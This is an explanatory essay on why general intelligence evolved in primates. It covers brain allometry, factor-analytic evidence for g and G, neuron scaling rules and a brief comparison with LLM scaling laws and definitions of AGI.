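# Why general intelligence evolved in primates, and what this implies for artificial general intelligence

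## What general intelligence means, in primates and in machines

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems, including new ones, across many unrelated domains. A person uses it to find water, settle a quarrel, mend a roof and learn chess. Humans belong to the primates, the order of mammals that also includes lemurs, monkeys and apes. Primates as a group have large brains for their body size, and biologists have argued for decades about why. The question now also interests people who build or worry about artificial intelligence, because human-level general intelligence is only known to have arisen in the human lineage.

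The alternative to general intelligence is a mind made of modules, which are cognitive mechanisms that evolution has specialised for one kind of problem. A module works fast, needs little learning, and is no use for anything else. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives the example of the digging wasp, which measures a hole before putting a larva and a prey item into it. The wasp is following a fixed routine, even though she seems to be measuring carefully, and if something interrupts her at any point, she has to start again from the first step.

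In chimpanzee communities that use tools, by contrast, a chimpanzee immediately sees a stick as a possible tool. Chimpanzees from communities without such tools do not, although the two groups are genetically indistinguishable, so the difference must come from what they learned while growing up. By adulthood the skill is about as automatic as the wasp's routine. Burkart and colleagues therefore warn against identifying modules by their speed and ease, because learned skills also become fast and easy with practice. They think a better sign of general ability is a set of skills that varies between individuals and between genetically similar populations. The same animal can also have both kinds of mechanism, as humans plainly do.

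Psychologists approach general intelligence statistically. When individuals who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, the factor behind the correlation is called g. The corresponding factor for differences between species is called G. Researchers disagree about whether either factor measures general intelligence in animals.

### The primate family tree

Biologists estimate when primate lineages split by counting differences between the DNA of living species and using fossils to estimate how fast those differences build up. The earliest split separated lemurs and their kin from the line that led to monkeys and apes. Craig, Hedges and Kumar (2024), in *Completing a molecular timetree of primates*, dated it to 71.3 million years ago using a tree of 455 species, while *Modeling the effects of climate risk on primates globally* (2026) gives 66.9 million. These dates are less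 certain than their decimals suggest. Dos Reis, Gunnell and colleagues (2018), in *Using Phylogenomic Data to Explore the Effects of Relaxed Clocks*, analyzed the same DNA under two sets of assumptions about fossils and mutation rates and got 74.4 and 84.8 million years, though the model behind the younger date fitted their data better.

The monkeys of the Americas split from the lineage of the other monkeys and apes a little over 40 million years ago, and the monkeys of Africa and Asia split from the apes roughly 30 million years ago. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) date the orangutan split to 18.2 to 19.6 million years ago, the gorilla split to 10.6 to 10.9 million, and the split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5 to 6.3 million. Every species on the human side of that last split is a hominin.

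The table sets brain volumes beside these dates. The figures for living non-human primates come from *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020), and those for hominins come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), which also gives a higher average for chimpanzees. All the figures are for the volume inside the skull, which is close to that of the brain.

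| Lineage | When (million years ago) | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Lemurs | split from the human line 67–74 | 1.6 (grey mouse lemur) to 32 (ruffed lemur) |
| Monkeys of Africa and Asia | split 29–33 | 64 (long-tailed macaque), 167 (olive baboon) |
| Orangutans | split 18–20 | 377 |
| Chimpanzees | split 5.5–8 | 368 or 405 |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | lived about 7 | 360–370 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | lived 3.9–3.0 | 446 |
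| *Homo erectus* | lived within the last 2 | 959 |
| *Homo naledi* | lived about 0.3 | 512 |
| *Homo sapiens* | living people | 1,330 |

In the table, *Sahelanthropus*, which many researchers count as the earliest hominin, is older than the date Yoo and colleagues calculate for the human–chimpanzee split. *Generation Length* (2026) attributes part of this conflict to guesses about the age at which apes breed. With measured generation lengths, 24.6 years in chimpanzees, the split moves back to 7 or 8 million years ago, which agrees with the fossils. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024) also puts it at about 7 million years ago. The difference doesn't affect the argument about intelligence, but "about six million years" is a rough estimate.

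The early hominins had ape-sized brains, and the threefold enlargement came later. It was also uneven, since *Homo naledi*, with a brain of about 500 ml, lived alongside relatives with much larger brains.

Raw volume is a poor guide on its own, because large animals have large brains. *Effect of temperature and glia in brain size enlargement* (2014) credits Snell with the first description of the pattern, in 1891. The general name for it is allometry: the way one body measure changes with another, usually written as a power law such as

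brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to data from many species. Across mammals b is below 1, so brain mass increases less than proportionally with body mass. If b were 0.75, an animal sixteen times heavier than another would have a brain only eight times heavier. Relative brain size compares an animal's brain with the size the curve predicts for its body, and humans lie far above the curve.

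It is not obvious which measure of the brain matters for intelligence. Mammal brains range from 0.04 grams in the Etruscan shrew to about 10 kilograms in the sperm whale, but *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (2025) points out that cognitive abilities vary far less. But Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, found that correcting for body size leaves little variation in primate brain size to explain, so rival explanations of primate brains often concern only a small remainder.

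### Why it is a puzzle

A heritable trait spreads when the animals that carry it leave, on average, more surviving offspring than those that do not. Suppose a slightly larger brain delays a female's first birth, so that she raises nine offspring in her life instead of ten. The variant spreads only if what she does with the extra brain saves more than one offspring. Each small increase in brain size must produce a net gain in surviving offspring when it occurs, because selection cannot favor it for abilities, such as algebra, that only distant descendants will have.

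Brains use a lot of energy for their size. According to *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, the brain makes up only 2 or 3% of body mass in mice, primates and humans, but it accounts for about 8% of the energy a mouse uses at rest, over 10% in primates and up to 20% in humans. Animals with large brains also tend to develop slowly and have fewer young. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017) describes the "expensive brain hypothesis", the idea that an animal that puts more resources into a large brain has fewer left for growth and reproduction.

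Any large brain has these disadvantages, but general intelligence has another, because its benefits come late and may not come at all. If a bird that hides food evolves a better memory for places and no other new ability, the improvement helps it from the first winter. An animal that has to learn its skills does things badly for part of its life, and may die before the learning is useful. Burkart and colleagues describe the problems that a wholly general mind would face. It must pick out what is relevant from everything it can see and hear. It must then choose, quickly enough to escape a predator, among possible actions whose number grows exponentially as they combine. Even a solution that works for the moment may not help it survive or reproduce. The researchers propose that general abilities evolved together with biases that guide them, such as a preference for attending to whatever the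 mother attends to.

General intelligence may be less unlikely to evolve than the textbook contrast with modules suggests, though its energy use and slow start still need explaining. Many evolutionary psychologists hold that modules evolve more easily, since selection can add or alter one without disturbing the rest. But there is little evidence that nervous systems work this way, even in invertebrates, where new behaviours seem to come mostly from putting existing neural tissue to new uses.

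Most lineages have not evolved large brains. Burkart and colleagues consider it plausible that all vertebrates started with a small set of modules and no general ability on top. The brains of fish, amphibians and reptiles still weigh only a fifth to a fiftieth as much as those of mammals and birds of the same body size. Brain mass is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and some small-brained animals learn well. Still, *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) rightly asks why big brains are so rare if their benefits are so obvious.

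### Possible, profitable, and full of skills

Researchers have offered many explanations for why primates evolved large brains, and Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, note that there is evidence for all of them. They argue that many of these explanations answer different questions. Some explain what had to change before animals could sustain a large brain (constraints). Others explain which problem a larger brain solved well enough to outweigh its disadvantages (selection). Still others describe what animals could do once they had the brain (consequences).

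Fruit shows how easily these are confused. A richer diet can supply the energy a larger brain needs. Fruit is also harder to predict in time and place than leaves are, so a better memory might bring in more food and give larger-brained animals an advantage. Knowing which tree ripens in which month, however, is a skill that a young animal has to acquire, perhaps by following its mother. A correlation between fruit-eating and brain size could reflect any of the three. Dunbar and Shultz stress that nearly all the evidence in this field is correlational. They add that removing a constraint is necessary for a large brain to evolve but not sufficient. Extra energy does not explain why an animal used it for neurons rather than for more offspring.

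Three questions therefore need separate answers: what made large brains possible, what made them advantageous, and what gave them their skills. The main candidates for the second are the demands of group life, the demands of finding and extracting food, and the chance to learn from others. The third goes a little beyond Dunbar and Shultz's consequences, since an animal's skills depend on what it experiences and on what other animals already know.

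### The machine side

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence at roughly the human level or above, though definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by results, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a machine with a thousand skills and no ability to learn another would score badly. The biological definition requires both breadth and learning, so it is closer to Chollet's.

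The debate centres on large language models. Their training begins with pretraining, in which a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict a large body of text or other data. For text, the network guesses the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. The resulting base model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer a question (Gros, 2025, *From generative AI to the brain*). Developers need a second stage, fine-tuning, to get useful replies. One form of further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an attempt, a person or program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

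A scaling law is a measured power law that links a model's prediction error to its parameters, its data or its training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training). Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported the best-known one:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss, the average prediction error on text outside the training set, N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a fitted constant. With enough data and training, α came to about 0.076. The matching exponents were about 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for compute. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take a model some 9,000 times larger. People were impressed that the same curve held over several orders of magnitude.

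Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the picture. They fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where D is the number of word fragments in the training data, A and B are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Their exponents look much larger than Kaplan's but describe only the error above that floor. The practical upshot concerned how to spend a budget. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models; Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute, because it had trained on over four times as much text.

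If data grows in step with parameters, compute grows as the square of model size. Gros applies this to brains: if a standard human brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take 60, and its owner would lag behind everyone else for most of that time. He offers this as a hypothesis, and it assumes that children learn at the same rates as models, which nobody has shown. Allometry and scaling laws share a mathematical form, which makes such comparisons tempting, but allometry predicts brain mass and scaling laws predict error. Neither formula includes a term for what an animal or a model can do, so linking either one to general intelligence requires separate evidence.

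Much of the disagreement about machines comes from different uses of the phrase "scaling alone". Strictly, it means increasing parameters, data and compute while keeping the architecture and training method the same. This includes training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text, but not adding a new reinforcement-learning stage, giving the model a search engine, or letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Many people use "scaling" loosely to cover all of these, since they all use more compute. The claim that scaling leads to AGI is much easier to defend in this loose sense, but it then means little more than that further work and money will produce AGI. The biological counterpart of the strict claim is that a human brain is an enlarged ape brain.

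Why did general intelligence evolve in primates when it takes so many resources and is so slow to bring benefits, and why did it develop so much further in one lineage of apes? Does the answer give any reason to think that machines can reach general intelligence, or that scaling alone would get them there?

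## Whether primates have a general cognitive ability

Chimpanzees learn to crack nuts and to deceive rivals. Biologists disagree about whether a single ability underlies such different skills, and they have mostly studied the question by looking at correlations between test scores.

### How a general factor is extracted

Suppose a researcher gives four tests to a hundred monkeys. The monkeys have to remember which cup hides a raisin, reach around a transparent barrier, drop a rule that no longer brings a reward, and open a puzzle box. For each pair of tests the researcher calculates a correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The results (invented here) might look like this:

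| | Memory | Barrier | Rule | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Barrier | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Rule | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Box | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. In factor analysis, the researcher looks for one unmeasured quantity that could produce the whole table. Each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with that quantity. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between tests i and j is the product of their loadings:

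r_ij = λ_i × λ_j

Loadings of 0.8 for memory, 0.7 for the barrier, 0.6 for the rule and 0.5 for the box reproduce the table exactly (for example, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for memory and the barrier). The square of each loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. These squares average 0.435, so the factor explains about 44% of the variance overall. According to Burkart and colleagues, g typically explains around 40% in people.

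Many animal researchers use principal component analysis instead, although van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, consider it the wrong method for finding an ability behind the scores. A principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible, including measurement error and variation peculiar to one test. For the invented table, the first component explains 57%, not 44%. Even four unrelated tests would give a first component that explains 25%. The percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable, and those from principal component analysis are always higher.

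A positive manifold doesn't show why the scores rise and fall together. The cause might be a shared ability, but it might also be good health or a calm temperament. The absence of a factor would not rule out general intelligence either, because the factor describes differences between animals, whereas a single animal can have general intelligence. If every monkey in a colony had the same powerful general ability, their scores would differ only because of luck and special skills, and would not correlate.

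### Individuals of the same species

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) ran the first broad test on a monkey, reported in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*. They gave 11 tasks to 22 captive cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one task, an experimenter put cereal behind barrier A five times in a row and then, in full view, behind barrier B, to see whether the monkey would still reach behind A. In another, the monkey had to grab a raisin swinging on a cable tie. The barrier task had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.54, and the raisin task had the lowest, 0.25. The general factor explained about 13% of the variance in task scores (the average squared loading), a third of the human figure.

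All the loadings were positive, but this is little evidence of a general ability, because the researchers calculated each one as the square root of a share of variance, which cannot be negative. Their second check is more informative. They used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task, and were right 64.5% of the time. Only 2.4% of 10,000 simulated data sets of random scores gave a higher success rate, so the tamarins probably did differ in something general. The effect was small, but some of the tasks were unreliable, and noisy measurement makes any factor look weaker than it is.

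Evidence of a general ability was weaker in other primates. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) reanalysed results from 17 tasks given to 99 animals of seven species, from long-tailed macaques to chimpanzees. Consistent differences between individuals of the same species, both general and specific to one kind of task, together accounted for less than 4% of the variance. But many of the scores came from only one to three trials per animal, which makes ability hard to distinguish from luck.

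The chimpanzee results conflict, even though two groups used much the same tests. Esther Herrmann and colleagues developed the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of tasks about the physical world (such as where food is now) and the social world (such as what a person is reaching for). One factor could not account for the individual differences they found. According to Amici and colleagues, one factor covered spatial tasks, a second covered two physical and two social tasks, and the remaining tasks belonged to neither. For *Chimpanzee Intelligence Is Heritable* (2014), William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to another population of 99 chimpanzees, and reviewers count this study among those that support g.

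Hopkins and colleagues also knew how the chimpanzees were related, and found that close relatives had more similar scores on some of the abilities, but not all. Relatives can also resemble each other because they grew up alike, but Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) note in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* that mother-reared chimpanzees in this population did no better than nursery-reared ones. They also report that overall performance was fairly stable when the researchers retested some of the animals two years later. The tests therefore measured something lasting and partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of its variation in the population. This doesn't show that the tests measured a general ability, since a narrow skill can be just as heritable as a broad one.

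The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. van Horik and colleagues raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and tested 31 of them on nine tasks. They found no significant factor across all nine, but when they analysed every possible set of six tasks, 14 of the 84 sets produced a significant factor, explaining between 28% and 35% of the variance. A researcher who chose one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants, with a figure not far below the human one. A researcher could also miss a real factor because of the tasks chosen, and neither the tamarin nor the chimpanzee researchers had dozens of alternative batteries to compare. In mice, researchers have reported factors explaining 23% to 44% of the variance, but Amici and colleagues object that nearly all the tasks were spatial.

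### Differences between species

The evidence for G, the factor on which species differ, looks much stronger. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) pooled published laboratory results on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) and fitted a single scale of performance. This scale predicted which of two genera would do better about 85% of the time, compared with 64.5% for individual tamarins.

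However, laboratory tests exist for few species and may favour some of them. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, therefore searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of innovation (a new solution to a problem), social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or enclosed food). They took data on tactical deception from an existing compilation. In total, their data covered 62 species.

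Raw counts of reports would have been misleading because people have studied chimpanzees far more than most monkeys, and so have had more chances to see them do something clever. Reader and colleagues estimated how many reports to expect for each species from the number of papers about it, then scored the species by the difference between the actual and expected numbers. All ten correlations between the five measures were positive, from 0.51 to 0.74. The first principal component explained 65% of the variance, with loadings from 0.74 for deception to 0.88 for tool use.

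Shared ancestry could inflate such a result, because ten macaque species that inherited the same habits from one ancestor are not ten independent cases. When the researchers compared evolutionary changes along separate branches instead of raw species scores, the component still explained 53% of the variance. It also remained when they excluded the great apes, whose behaviour observers might be more willing to call intelligent.

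They then placed the scores on the primate family tree. High scores appeared separately in capuchins (South American monkeys), baboons, macaques and apes, with lower-scoring relatives in between. The history that needs the fewest changes has four independent rises. If the common ancestor of apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia had already scored high, many lineages would have had to lose the ability later. Four rises would mean that primates evolved high general intelligence repeatedly, although the scores for little-studied species could be very inaccurate.

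Nobody tested animals for this data set. Correcting for the number of papers cannot remove bias in how observers interpret what they see, and a species with skilful hands will do better at both tool use and extractive foraging without being more intelligent. Reader and colleagues mention better motor control and perception as possible reasons the measures rise together. They also compared their scores with Deaner's laboratory results. In the 18 cases with both kinds of data, the correlation was 0.6, falling to a little under 0.5 after allowing for ancestry. This is decent agreement between two very different methods, and the best reason to think the counts reflect more than primatologists' research habits.

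Later studies of G rely on the same counts, so they add less evidence than independent studies would. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) took four of its five measures from Reader and colleagues and the fifth, deception, from a 1990 survey of members of scientific societies. Across 69 species, the measures with higher loadings on G differed more between species and had evolved faster. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that selection had acted mainly on G. But the pattern is based on only five measures, and it could also arise without any selection on G. If most species score close to zero on a measure, it varies little between species, so its correlations with the other measures, and therefore its loading on G, will tend to be low.

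Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, estimated G for 68 extinct species. They fitted a line relating brain volume to G in living non-human primates, then used it to estimate a score for each fossil skull. Chimpanzees score 1.2 standard deviations, *Homo erectus* 3.6, living humans 5.1 and Neanderthals 5.3. The steepest rise came after the human lineage split from that of gorillas, about 10 million years ago.

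The scores for extinct species and for living humans are calculated from brain volume, not behaviour. Neanderthals outrank us in this list only because their average brain was slightly larger. The method also assumes that the line relating brain volume to G holds for brains nearly three times as large as any used to fit it, and the line fits poorly even within the original range. Western gorillas have brains of about 490 ml and a G score of 0.02, close to the average, while *Paranthropus robustus*, an extinct hominin with a brain of 493 ml, gets 1.47. Because the fossil scores only restate brain volume, they cannot serve as separate evidence that general intelligence rose.

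### Testing several species directly

When researchers give the same tasks to several species, the general factor shrinks. Amici and colleagues estimated how much of the variation came from some species being better at everything, and how much from species being better at one kind of task. Each accounted for 17%, and the remaining 66% was error. Spider monkeys were unexpectedly good at choosing the cloth or string that was connected to food, and orangutans at resisting a tempting wrong response.

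Half of the systematic variation was therefore general, although the researchers present the result as support for a partly modular mind. Most experimenters had tested only one kind of task, so a difference between experimenters could look like a difference between species. But when Amici and colleagues looked only at the three monkey species that one person had tested, the task-specific share was still 13%.

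The lemur results are harder to fit with a single scale of cognitive ability. Fichtel and colleagues gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to three lemur species and compared them with chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and macaques that had taken the same tests. A mouse lemur's brain is less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the seven species did not differ overall on the social tasks. On the physical tasks, chimpanzees did better than all three lemur species and orangutans better than two, but neither monkey species clearly did better than the lemurs. The larger-brained species had their most consistent advantage in keeping track of objects in space.

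Fichtel and colleagues rightly do not conclude that a mouse lemur is as clever as a monkey. In most tasks the animal chose between two or three options, so it could get a third to a half of the rewards by guessing and had little reason to think harder. In other work, marmosets and squirrel monkeys improved on a memory task when the number of options rose from two to nine. Some tasks can also be passed without the skill they are meant to test. In one, a person repeatedly reaches towards a cup, and the animal is supposed to infer that the person wants what is inside, but it could also pass by picking the cup nearest the moving hand. Lemurs chose correctly in 71% to 84% of trials, and apes did worse. The battery also includes some basic skills that fish and insects have, and a test that nearly all animals pass cannot reveal a difference in general ability.

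Recent work has added to the doubts about a single scale. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) introduces a collection of studies. One compared rhesus macaques, which have a despotic social life, with the more tolerant Barbary macaques and found no difference in social cognition. Another examined *Heliconius* butterflies, whose brain centres for learning and memory have expanded greatly. These butterflies have unusually good long-term visual memory, but they learn smells no better than their relatives do. At least in insects, then, selection can improve one kind of learning without improving another. Leadbeater and Thornton would prefer biologists to study what each animal's mind does for it rather than rank species by human-like abilities.

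### What else could produce the correlations

An animal that is frightened of the apparatus will do badly on every task, and its low scores will look like low general intelligence. Schubiger and colleagues collected many such effects. Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on the physical tasks of the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Anxious macaques were slower to drop an old rule. Baboons and macaques judged quantities better when they chose between inedible tokens than between piles of food, presumably because the food distracted them. Schubiger and colleagues think these problems are manageable if experimenters check that the animals are paying attention. However, few researchers have checked whether primate tests measure what they are supposed to, and poor tests can hide a real general factor as easily as they can create a false one.

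Correlations can also arise from separate skills that help each other grow. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this for people in 2006, and it is known as the mutualism model. A child who remembers more learns words faster, and knowing more words makes things easier to remember. In the simplest case there are two skills, x₁ and x₂. Each has its own independent limit, K₁ or K₂, and gains a fraction m of the other's level:

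x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂  and  x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the finished skills is 2m/(1 + m²). When m = 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, about the size of those in the invented table, although the model contains no common cause. Burkart and colleagues point out that larger brains take longer to mature, which gives skills more time to strengthen each other, so the model could also explain differences between species. Under mutualism, an animal can be just as capable across domains, but there is no single underlying quantity that selection might have increased. Mutualism also predicts that the correlations should be weak in infants and grow with age, which researchers could check by testing young primates repeatedly as they mature.

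In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, a commentary on Burkart's article, David Shuker, Louise Barrett and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection. They argued that general intelligence of this kind is a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait, so we cannot learn from a pattern in test scores how a mind works or how it evolved. Similarly, people who run fast also tend to swim well, even though they have no organ dedicated to athletic ability.

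The objection is right about how minds work. Banerjee and colleagues had made much the same distinction in defence of g, arguing that even if a mind consisted entirely of modules, a property such as the speed of nerve signals could make all of them work better or worse. But the objection is too strong when applied to evolution. "Athletic ability" is an abstraction, but lung capacity is a real trait. If lung capacity is heritable and helps animals survive, selection can increase it and so improve both running and swimming. Selection could act in the same way on whatever produces g, though no one has identified what that is.

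Other commentators doubted that g and G have the same cause. As Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues summarise the argument, individuals may differ because some carry more harmful mutations, which make them slightly worse at everything, while species differ in how their brains are built. In their reply, Burkart and colleagues took up another commentary's suggestion that tests too easy or too hard for most animals hide the match between the two factors. They thought it increasingly plausible that g and G are the same.

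### From a factor to an ability

Burkart and colleagues accept that finding g in an animal species is not enough to show general intelligence. They define general intelligence by reasoning and flexible behaviour, and require independent evidence that an animal's g score reflects these. Human g has such evidence. It predicts how well people reason about unfamiliar problems. It is closely related to executive functions, the control processes that hold information in mind, suppress impulses and switch between rules; its average correlation with working memory is 0.72. It is heritable and related to brain size and the thickness of the cortex. It also predicts school results, job performance and even survival better than narrower abilities do. An animal factor that correlated with none of these might reflect only an ability to learn which cup holds the reward.

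In 2017 Burkart and colleagues judged that studies of rodents were increasingly meeting such criteria, but that hardly anyone had applied them to primates or birds. The few results for primates are partial. Chimpanzee scores are partly heritable. In the tamarins, the three tasks with the highest loadings all required the monkey to suppress its first response. This fits the link with executive functions, but the factor may have been only self-control. The evidence is weakest for a link with survival. According to Leadbeater and Thornton, a 2025 review of studies that compared wild animals' test scores with measures such as winter survival or clutch size found that 70% of them showed no effect. Samples were often small, and animals may have been hungry or distracted when tested, so the studies may have missed real effects. But until such effects are found, it is hard to show that selection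 favours general ability today.

The case that some primates have general intelligence does not depend on any of these factors. Chimpanzees' learned use of sticks is evidence for it, and Reader and colleagues describe a comparable case in rooks, which use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, and so are unlikely to have evolved a module for tool use. General intelligence means learning of this kind, and the evidence for it is good. There is moderate evidence that species differ in it along a common scale, with large exceptions for particular skills. Most of that evidence comes from published anecdotes, which agree fairly well with laboratory tests. Individual monkeys and apes may also differ in g, as people do, but the evidence for this is weak.

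## How primate brains gain neurons as they grow

Mammal brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons, the cells that process signals and pass them on. Researchers used to treat brain size as a stand-in for the number of neurons because they assumed that all mammal brains followed one plan, so that a pig's brain and a monkey's brain of the same weight would contain about the same number. Few people had checked, because counting billions of cells was slow. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster method, the isotropic fractionator, and the counts that followed revealed large differences between brains of similar size.

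### Counting neurons in a liquid

The older approach is to cut the brain into thin slices, count the cells in small windows under a microscope, and scale the count up to the whole brain. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that a nucleus lying across the cut between two slices appears in both, so the researcher may count it twice. Neurons are also denser in some places than in others, so a few badly placed windows can distort the total.

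Herculano-Houzel and Lent avoided both problems by turning the tissue into a liquid. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps. The researchers cut a preserved brain into its main parts, weigh each part and grind it up in a solution. A detergent in the solution breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei glow. The researchers measure the volume of the liquid, shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in at least four tiny samples. If the samples average a million nuclei per millilitre and the liquid fills 200 millilitres, the tissue contained 200 million cells.

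A second stain identifies the neurons by attaching to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. If 30% of the nuclei take up the stain, 60 million of the 200 million cells were neurons. The stain misses a few types of neuron, but according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, these are too few to affect the totals. Repeated samples from the same tissue usually vary by 10% or less, and the results agree with those of careful slice counting. However, grinding the tissue destroys all information about how the neurons were connected.

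### What ten times the neurons weighs

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared counts from 41 species, 15 of them primates. The cells that are not neurons, mostly the supporting cells known as glia, are about equally dense in every species and every part of the brain. Neurons differ greatly. The relation between the mass of a brain, M, and its number of neurons, N, is again a power law:

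M = c × N^b

If b were 1, a brain with ten times the neurons would weigh ten times as much. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* (Neves, Ferreira and colleagues, 2014) gives b as 1.499 for rodents and rabbits and 1.130 for primates. With ten times the neurons, a rodent brain is therefore about 32 times heavier (10^1.499) and a primate brain 13.5 times heavier (10^1.130). The difference is larger in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and reasoning. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found cortical exponents of 1.087 for primates and 1.688 for the other mammals, so a cortex with ten times the neurons has 12 times the mass in a primate and 49 times the mass in the others.

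The reason is the size of the neurons. As the cortex of a non-primate gains neurons, the average neuron gets larger, including its branches and long output fibre. When the number of neurons increases tenfold, the number per milligram falls by about 80% in a non-primate but only about 30% in a primate. Primate neurons mostly stayed small as the cortex grew, rather than evolving to be unusually small.

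A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 20 kg. Humans have about 86 billion neurons: 16 billion in the cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement) and less than a billion elsewhere. The estimate starts from the rock hyrax, whose brain weighs 16.9 g and has 756 million neurons. The hyrax is a relative of the elephants, not a rodent, but Neves and colleagues found that small members of its group have the same number of neurons as rodents of similar brain mass. Humans have 114 times as many neurons as the hyrax. Rodent brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.499, so the brain would weigh about 1,210 times as much as the hyrax's (114^1.499).

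The 20 kg figure is very uncertain, because the calculation extrapolates far beyond any real rodent. Raising or lowering the exponent by its standard error of 0.107 gives a range of 12 to 34 kg, and a formula fitted to many orders of non-primate mammals, with an exponent of 1.291, gives only 6 kg. The primate formula gives 1.6 kg, close to the weight of a real human brain, so a human number of neurons would still need a much heavier brain in any of these other animals than in a primate.

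Mammal groups that separated around 100 million years ago still share the non-primate rule for the cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer from this that early mammals followed the rule and that the ancestors of primates departed from it. If so, primates have gained many more neurons than other mammals from the same increase in brain size. This helps to explain why larger brains benefited primates more, but not what the neurons were useful for or how the animals got the energy to run them.

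### Whales, elephants and clever birds

The two rules predict very different neuron counts for the largest brains. Kazu and colleagues counted neurons in five hoofed mammals, including a young giraffe. Its heavily folded cortex weighed 390 g and contained 1.7 billion neurons, about as many as the cortex of a rhesus macaque, whose entire brain weighs 93 g. Whales are close relatives of the hoofed mammals, so the researchers predicted that even a very large whale cortex would have fewer neurons than ours.

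Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, tested this on one whale. They divided the cortex of its right hemisphere into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each, and doubled the total to estimate the number in the whole cortex. The whale's cortex weighed 2,052 g and had 3.2 billion neurons. The human cortex in Herculano-Houzel's data weighs 1,233 g and has 16 billion. For a cortex as heavy as the whale's, the formula for non-primates predicts 3.4 billion neurons, and the formula for primates predicts 35.9 billion.

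In 2007 Eriksen and Pakkenberg estimated from slices of minke whale cortex that it contained 12.8 billion neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think this earlier study sampled far too little tissue, since it used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The two teams' figures for other cells roughly agree, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues take as a sign that their own method is sound. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the stain had missed nine or ten billion neurons, they would have been counted among the 133 billion other cells and would barely have changed that total. The better argument is that the neuron count closely matches a prediction from related animals, and that the same method finds 16 billion neurons in a human cortex. Still, the result comes from one whale and from the group that developed the method,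 so an independent count would be valuable.

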